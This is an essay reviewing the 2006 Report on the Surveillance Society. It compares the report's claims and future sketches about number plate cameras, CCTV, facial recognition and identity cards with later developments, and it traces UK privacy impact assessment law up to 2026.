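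Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) uses cameras that read vehicle plates and check them against databases. The police planned a national centre that could process 35 million reads a day, rising to 50 million by 2008, and planned to keep the records for two years. The actual number of reads took longer to reach those capacities. It was around 30 million a day in the mid-2010s and has since passed 60 million. The police now normally keep records for one year. The report's warning about errors has held up. One study it cited found accuracy of about 96 per cent, which would mean 1.4 million mistakes in 35 million daily reads.

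The report quoted a Home Office study's conclusion that CCTV schemes had "little overall effect on crime levels". That study, Gill and Spriggs (2005), evaluated 13 CCTV projects in town centres, car parks, hospitals and housing estates. It compared recorded crime before and after installation, and with crime in similar areas that had no new cameras. Crime fell significantly relative to the comparison area in only two of the projects.

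Later research has been more favourable to the cameras. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, combined 76 evaluations from 40 years and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to areas without. The benefit was largest in car parks, and greater where staff actively watched the screens or where the cameras came with other measures. There was no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras may not explain all of the car park result, since operators often improved the lighting and hired guards at the same time, as the campaign group No CCTV observed in *Camera surveillance in Jersey* (2013). "Little overall effect" was a fair summary in 2006 but is now too pessimistic. The report's broader complaint still holds, because the Home Office bought the cameras long before it had good evidence about them.

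### The Jones family, 2006 and 2016

The 2006 report follows an invented family, the Joneses, much as Norris followed his invented Londoner, Reams. The family consists of Gareth, a call centre manager, his wife Yasmin, their children Ben, Sara and Toby, and Yasmin's mother Geeta. Over a week, they encounter airport checks, loyalty cards, school cameras and credit checks. Their story is better documented than Reams's day, with footnotes to systems that already existed. But although Ball and colleagues wrote that most people met much of this surveillance every day, they conceded in a footnote that both parents have jobs with comparatively large amounts of it.

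The Report on the Surveillance Society then moved the family to 2016, at the same ages, in a series of short sketches. Raab and his co-authors said they "did not want to get into the business of futurology or prediction" and that plans often fail. For the story, they assumed that every system worked as its makers advertised, an assumption they had warned readers against elsewhere. They also called the sketches "fairly conservative" and wanted regulators to use them to anticipate change. It would be unfair to judge the sketches as forecasts, but reasonable to ask whether they would have prepared a regulator for the right things.

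The road sketch was close. In it, cameras read Gareth's number plate wherever he drives, and automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) was nationwide by 2016. But the system in the sketch also charges his bank account for each mile, which no government has introduced. In November 2025 the Treasury announced a mileage charge for electric cars, to start in 2028, and proposed to use odometer readings without tracking journeys.

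Drones arrived later than in the story, where the police introduce small remote-controlled aircraft for the 2012 Olympics and then keep them. Ben finds one overhead at an anti-war protest. In reality, police forces were mostly still running trials in 2016, and *Proportionate surveillance* still referred to the "advent" of drones in October 2017. Drones soon became ordinary police equipment. In March 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown, Derbyshire Police used one to film people walking in the Peak District and published the footage to shame them.

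Implanted chips were the clearest miss. In the story, the shopping centre's best customers pay £200 for a chip in the arm that lets them pay by scan and gives them discounts and access to a VIP lounge. The report had some real examples: a Spanish nightclub that offered implants to its patrons, about 70 American patients with degenerative brain conditions, and two employees of an Ohio security firm. A few enthusiasts still have implants, but most shoppers never needed one because contactless cards and phones did the same job without surgery. The story was right about the commercial bargain, since British supermarkets now routinely charge less to customers who let them record their purchases.

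The Report on the Surveillance Society also predicted that life-logging, in which people record almost everything they do, would be "starting to become mainstream" by 2016. Almost nobody was doing it by then, and Narrative, a Swedish company that sold a small clip-on camera for life-logging, ran out of money that year. Millions of people broadcast selected parts of their lives on social media, often live, and by 2026 some were wearing glasses with cameras. The sketch correctly predicted that people would record themselves voluntarily, but it overestimated how much they would want to keep.

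The report's best guess, in a footnote, is that by 2016 most people will carry a handheld device combining telephone, internet and navigation, and that anyone carrying one can therefore be tracked. Apple released the first iPhone nine months after the report was finished.

### Facial recognition

The report describes facial recognition in two opposite ways. In the 2016 story it is universal, small cameras are fitted at eye level in lampposts, and street lights adjust to help the software. In the chapter on technology, Ball and colleagues concluded that it could not provide "any kind of reliable security even against known terrorists". The best system in an American test in 2002 had identified only 74 per cent of people under ideal conditions, and the test did not account for how rare wanted faces are in a crowd.

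That was a reasonable reading of the 2002 results, but later tests have made it out of date. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches through millions of good-quality photographs. Live recognition is harder, because people are moving and may not be looking at the camera. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used, and reported in 2023 that it recognised 89 per cent of the people on its watchlist as they walked past.

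The 2006 report's point about rare faces still applies. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the laboratory found about one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by. If 60,000 people walk past and one of them is wanted, the police can expect ten false alerts and will probably get the true one. A stricter threshold reduces the false alerts but misses more wanted people. Whatever its other faults, the practice is no longer useless. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests, and ten false alerts among more than three million faces, in the year to September 2025.

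Eight of those ten false alerts concerned black people. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but a separate test that the Home Office published in December 2025 found a large disparity in the software for searching stored police photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly offered a match for 5.5 per cent of black subjects and 4 per cent of Asian subjects, against 0.04 per cent of white subjects. The DNA database has a similar imbalance, but here some of the inequality comes from the software itself.

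Live facial recognition was nowhere near universal in August 2016, when the Metropolitan Police held its first trial, at the Notting Hill Carnival. The force later used it mostly from vans. Lindsey Chiswick, who has served as the force's director of intelligence, told MPs that each van and its cameras formed a closed network. When the chair asked whether every CCTV camera in London was being used to look for people on the watchlist, she answered "Absolutely not", according to a House of Commons transcript. In October 2025 the force began a trial in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture, including lampposts, which it switched on only when officers were nearby. The sketch had the location right but the date about nine years too early.

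The law has moved more slowly. *The state of surveillance* (2019), a post on the government's camera blog, called for an independent review of the law on overt cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police carried on under revised policies, relying on their common-law powers and on general data protection, equality and human rights law. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. The following month, before the consultation had closed, ministers announced that they would increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to fifty.

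### Identity cards

The darkest sketch concerns Ben's friend Aaron, who refuses an identity card on principle. The card is officially voluntary, but without it he cannot get a government job, benefits or a student loan, or travel by plane or mainline train. When security guards stop the two friends after a protest, Ben shows his card and goes home, while Aaron, a young black man without a card, is held for questioning.

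By 2016 the card no longer existed, as the coalition had abolished it six years earlier. But Parliament had created a similar dependence on documents through less visible rules. Employers already had to check that staff could legally work in Britain, and from 2016 landlords throughout England had to check that tenants could legally rent. Since 2023 voters in England have had to show photographic identification at polling stations for local and parliamentary elections. Each rule accepts several documents, so no single card is essential, but someone with no papers at all would have some of Aaron's difficulties.

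The idea of a national scheme returned in September 2025, when Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity that people would keep on their phones. It would be compulsory for proving the right to work by the end of the Parliament. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 ministers dropped the requirement. Employers would still have to make the checks digitally, but workers could use other documents, such as a passport. Ministers continued to promote the digital identity as a convenient way to use public services. Aaron's card was also voluntary, but he ran into trouble as one service after another stopped accepting anything else.

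## Whether privacy regulation could restrain surveillance

After describing surveillance, Ball and colleagues devoted the last chapter of the 2006 report to ways of limiting it. This chapter is the closest to Raab's own research, and seven of its footnotes cite *The Governance of Privacy*, his book with Colin Bennett. Ball and colleagues used "regulation" to mean anything that limits how organisations handle personal data, including a statute, a trade association's code, the design of a database and a customer's decision to withhold her address.

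### Two views of privacy law

Most data protection laws rest on the fair information principles, a set of rules developed in the 1970s. Under these principles, an organisation should state why it wants personal data, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and get consent before using the data for anything else. It should keep the data accurate and secure, delete it when it is no longer needed, and let people see and correct their own records.

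Many surveillance scholars thought these principles were a poor basis for controlling surveillance, because they protect individuals and mostly concern procedure. An organisation can comply with them and still sort people unfairly. Other scholars, including Bennett, thought the principles could apply much more broadly. For example, an employer who tracks delivery drivers by satellite is collecting personal data for a purpose, so a regulator can ask whether that purpose requires tracking them during lunch.

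Ball and colleagues took a position between the two. They did not accept that legislators and regulators had focused on the wrong problem for nearly forty years, and they knew of no other framework as systematic. But they struggled to see how the principles would work once sensors in streets, homes and workplaces collected data constantly. They wanted to rebuild the framework, keeping what still worked and adding questions about why organisations watch people and how this affects society. The American sociologist Gary Marx had drawn up 29 such questions in 1998.

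The footnotes cite Lyon's books for the critical view and Bennett's papers for the defence, so the middle position may partly reflect a negotiation between Lyon and Raab. It is still defensible, because the principles give a regulator grounds to object when the police search travel records without good reason, but offer little help in deciding whether an insurer should make customers who pay less wait longer.

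### Five instruments

The Report on the Surveillance Society assessed five kinds of instrument and judged that none could work alone. One was international agreements, which had spread the same principles through dozens of countries. The best known came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Council of Europe. The European Union's 1995 directive also required member states to write the principles into law. The agreements gave regulators a common vocabulary, but they also encouraged box-ticking because most of the duties they created were procedural.

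National laws add a regulator with powers and, usually, a route to the courts. The authors mention SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, whose customers' details were disclosed to the CIA. Outrage alone would probably achieve little, but a law gives people grounds to challenge such a disclosure. Yet laws on policing and terrorism often override privacy law, and the United States had no comprehensive privacy law. Critics also suspected that a weak law could make surveillance look legitimate.

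Governments that wanted to spare business the burden of legislation preferred self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes its own code. A code can fit the details of a trade better than a statute. But trade associations might not punish their own members severely enough to deter violations, and the authors compared the arrangement to foxes in charge of henhouses. They added that the codes take their standards from existing laws and agreements, so offering them as a replacement for those makes little sense.

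Privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption and anonymous web browsing, can protect people without relying on organisations to behave well. But they need buyers, as the Royal Academy of Engineering also recognised, and several sophisticated anonymity tools had already failed because too few people bought them.

Individuals can protect themselves by opting out, reading the small print or complaining to a regulator. Some proposals would also let them own their data and charge for it. Regulators rely on such people for information about dubious practices. But the Report on the Surveillance Society says that only a minority could do all this well, and privacy that costs extra favours people with money.

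### Why the instruments fell short

Regulators often call these instruments a toolkit. The Report on the Surveillance Society criticises the metaphor because privacy instruments, unlike a hammer and a screwdriver, depend on each other. A regulator with few staff needs journalists to expose abuses and members of the public to complain, and an engineer who can build in encryption needs a client who asks for it. Nobody was responsible for coordinating these instruments.

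Regulation was also split between countries, while data crossed borders easily. A joint working party of European regulators had produced well over a hundred opinions and papers since 1997, on subjects ranging from biometrics to the passenger records that airlines sent to the United States. The authors could not tell how much influence this work had on governments, which were then putting counter-terrorism first.

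The rules had also fallen behind the technology. Lawmakers had designed them in the mainframe era to protect information about people, and courts now had to stretch them to cover bodies and movement through physical space. A new law for each new device would only have produced more of a patchwork. The laws still did little about social sorting.

### The case for impact assessment

Ball and colleagues proposed that organisations carry out a privacy impact assessment before they build a system. The system's promoters trace where its data will come from and who will use it, identify the risks to the people concerned, and look for ways to reduce those risks. The assessment covers more than whether the system is legal. The promoters should repeat it when the system changes and, ideally, publish the result. Ball and colleagues stressed that the aim was to make data processing safer, not to stop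 it.

Privacy impact assessments predated the 2006 report. Warren, Bayley and colleagues, in *Privacy Impact Assessments*, trace the concept to at least the 1970s and its systematic development to North America and Australia in the mid-1990s. The 2006 report took its definition from Blair Stewart, a New Zealand official, and noted that the United States and Canada already required assessments for new federal systems. In Britain, the National Consumer Council had recommended them in 2005. The ICO had long wanted them, but Warren (2007), in *Stolen identity*, found that its calls and those of outside experts had so far gone unheeded, particularly over the national identity register.

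The 2006 report added the surveillance impact assessment, which would cover effects on groups and on society as well as on privacy. The report adapted some of Marx's questions for this assessment. Does the technique cause unwarranted harm or disadvantage? Does it serve the community, the people watched or only the organisation collecting the data? If it is very costly, what would happen without it? For the insurer with three queues, a privacy assessment would examine what the company told its customers and how long it kept their records. A surveillance assessment would also examine which customers waited longest and whether they were already worse off. Governments had broadened their assessments in this way before, when they began to consider the environmental effects of roads and housing.

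The authors acknowledged that staff might treat an assessment as a form to fill in, or complete it without affecting any decision, and that some risks were impossible to quantify. They said that widening assessments to cover social effects would be a "sea-change" that few countries' privacy regimes might find legally or politically possible. They offered sample questions but no worked example.

The Report on the Surveillance Society was less clear about who could reject a bad system. It said that an organisation ideally carries out its own assessment and "owns" it, which sounds a lot like the self-regulation the report had just criticised. Publication would help, and the report also called for regulators to have more powers, more money and a legal right to see plans early, though it acknowledged that this would read as a wish-list.

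### The handbook of 2007

The ICO commissioned a handbook on privacy impact assessment in the summer of 2007. Warren and colleagues wrote it after studying how other countries carried out these assessments. Their team included Bennett and Roger Clarke, whose term "dataveillance" the 2006 report had used. They devised a screening test so that small projects would not bear the cost of a full assessment. Staff first answered 11 questions, such as whether a project would combine personal data from several sources or end people's anonymity, to find out whether it needed a full assessment. If it didn't, they answered 15 more to find out whether it needed a smaller one.

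The regulator launched the handbook that December at a conference on the "surveillance society" in Manchester, according to Out-Law News' *Organisations should run privacy impact assessments, says ICO*. The theme suggests that the 2006 report helped lead to the handbook. But the assessment method came largely from abroad, and the Cabinet Office made assessments compulsory for central government in 2008, after the tax authority lost the child benefit discs.

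Even where privacy impact assessments were compulsory, project managers often saw them as a burden, public relations managers were wary of publishing them, and some security officers felt that they threatened their own expertise. The ICO lacked the staff to check the results. There was also a risk that companies would buy assessments to legitimise controversial products. Warren and colleagues cite the argument over an assessment that consultants carried out in 2008 for Phorm, an online advertising company.

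Raab helped to examine the results five years later as a co-author of *Privacy impact assessment and risk management* (Wright, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2013), a study for the ICO. The researchers sent questions to 829 contacts in companies, central government, local authorities and the health service. More than two-thirds of the organisations that replied had carried out an assessment. That figure probably overstates how common assessments were, since organisations that had never done one had less reason to reply. The researchers also found 26 published reports, only two of them from the private sector. Almost all of the reports they examined dated from before the project was final, when staff could still change the design. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that staff changed anything. Several organisations promised to update their reports, but the researchers could find only one update.

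### The 2010 update

By then Raab had led the network's update, *The Surveillance Society* (Raab, Ball and colleagues, 2010). Parliament's request had prompted it, and the ICO published it with the Commissioner's own recommendations.

They found that surveillance had grown in almost every area they examined. The DNA database now held profiles of more than 7 per cent of the population. About 10,000 cameras were reading number plates for the police, who could also use London's congestion charge cameras for national security. Middlesbrough had fitted loudspeakers to seven of its cameras so that staff could shame people who misbehaved. In one survey, 7 per cent of teachers reported cameras monitoring classrooms. Facebook had made public some details that its users had shared only with friends, though it partly reversed the change after protests.

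An advertising campaign for motor oil was an odd example of function creep that no official had planned. Roadside cameras in London read the number plates of passing cars, and billboards then displayed each registration with the right grade of oil for the car. The vehicle details appear to have come from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency through two other companies. The agency had not agreed to this use and complained when it found out.

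Raab and colleagues denied that Britain was a police state or that anyone was conspiring against the public, and said evidence for either was lacking. The dispute over ContactPoint, the children's database, led them to complain of a "hyperbolic fog". They held people who largely agreed with them to the same standard. *Database State*, a well-known 2009 review, had rated the legality of 46 government databases, but Raab and colleagues declined to endorse its ratings because they were not satisfied that its method was reliable.

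They thought regulation might not have kept up with surveillance. The ICO could now impose large fines, and both the handbook and a new code for CCTV were improvements. But its new inspection powers did not cover companies or the public sector outside central government. The authors did not contradict the sceptical view that there were few examples anywhere of an assessment changing an organisation's plans. When ministers dropped a plan to make pubs install cameras, the industry's complaints about cost seem to have mattered more than data protection.

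Christopher Graham, who had succeeded Thomas as Commissioner, made six recommendations to Parliament. He asked for:

- wider use of impact assessments and privacy-enhancing technologies by government and business;
- strong privacy settings by default in new online services;
- a privacy impact assessment for Parliament to read alongside any bill that particularly affected privacy;
- a chance for the Commissioner to give Parliament a reasoned opinion on such measures;
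- a formal report, after a law had come into force, on how well it worked and whether the country still needed it;
- expiry dates, or sunset clauses, in some especially intrusive laws.

Parliament later tried an expiry date. Its 2014 emergency law on keeping communications data was due to lapse at the end of 2016. The deadline guaranteed a second debate, but the result may not have been what Graham hoped for. Parliament replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which widened the Government's powers by also letting ministers require internet companies to keep records of the services their customers connected to.

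### Raab's later proposals

*Protecting information privacy* (Raab and Goold, 2011), a study for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, was blunter than the update, calling the British approach to protecting personal information "fundamentally flawed". Several statutes overlapped and left gaps, and different commissioners, tribunals and courts enforced them, so people could hardly work out where to complain. Public bodies could authorise much of their own covert surveillance without asking a judge.

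They recommended adopting clear privacy principles to guide all future legislation, reforming existing laws to match, making the system of regulators more coherent, and giving more support to protective technology and public education. The 2016 Act made the regulatory system somewhat more coherent by replacing three surveillance commissioners with one, and it required judges to approve the most intrusive warrants. Parliament has not adopted the general principles.

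Raab also returned to the assessment of surveillance in Raab and Wright (2012), in *Surveillance*, which said that an organisation might even abandon a project if its assessment revealed faults that nobody could fix. This goes a little further than the 2006 report, which stated firmly that assessments were not for stopping projects. Wright, Friedewald and Gellert (2015), in *Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology*, then turned the idea into a procedure, tested by a European research project, that covers ethical, social, economic and political effects as well as privacy.

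Official practice, however, was narrowing. The ICO's handbook had recognised four types of privacy, concerning a person's information, body, behaviour and communications. In 2012 the European Commission proposed to make assessments compulsory, but only for data protection, and in 2014 the ICO cut its four types to two. In *Privacy principles, risks and harms*, Wright and Raab (2014) objected that data protection was only one type of privacy. They listed further principles and the harms that could follow from breaching them, to give assessors something definite to look for. Their worry was reasonable, because an organisation can follow every rule about personal data and still make people afraid to attend a protest.

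### The legal duty since 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that replaced the 1995 directive, took effect in May 2018, and Britain kept its main rules after leaving the EU. An organisation must now carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The law's examples include large-scale monitoring of public places and automated profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the Commissioner before going ahead. The police have a similar duty under the Data Protection Act 2018.

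The law also requires the Government to consult the Commissioner when it prepares legislation on processing personal data. Ministers had rejected such a duty when the Lords proposed it in 2009.

This duty to assess is in one respect wider than Raab and his colleagues had feared, because "rights and freedoms" includes freedom from discrimination. But it does not apply to an organisation that sorts people without using personal data. Organisations that do carry out an assessment don't have to publish it, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it was any good. In *Information Privacy*, Raab looks critically at the ethical schemes that organisations adopted to satisfy the new rules, and thinks that accountability needs more serious attention.

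Several of the failures are on public record. In 2020 the Government admitted that it had launched NHS Test and Trace, its coronavirus contact-tracing programme for England, without the required assessment. South Wales Police did assess their facial recognition system, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to privacy. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, a question close to those the 2006 report wanted surveillance assessments to examine. In 2024, after a Home Office pilot to fit satellite tags to up to 600 migrants had ended, the ICO found that the department had not properly assessed how intrusive the tagging was.

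These cases show that the duty has some force, since a court or regulator can act on a missing or careless assessment. They also show that this tends to happen late, even though assessments are meant to come first. The cases are not a fair sample, though, because a team that drops an intrusive feature at the design stage has no reason to announce it, which makes successes much harder to find than failures.

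The duty has survived one attempt to weaken it. A Conservative bill would have replaced it with a lighter assessment, but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Labour passed instead, kept the duty. Other changes in that Act, most of which took effect in February 2026, loosen the principles that the 2006 report had defended. In more circumstances, organisations may make significant decisions about people entirely by computer, provided they tell those affected and let them contest the result, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act also lists purposes, including detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, that generally count as compatible with an organisation's original reason for collecting the data. Some of this reuse would count as function creep in the 2006 report's sense of the term.
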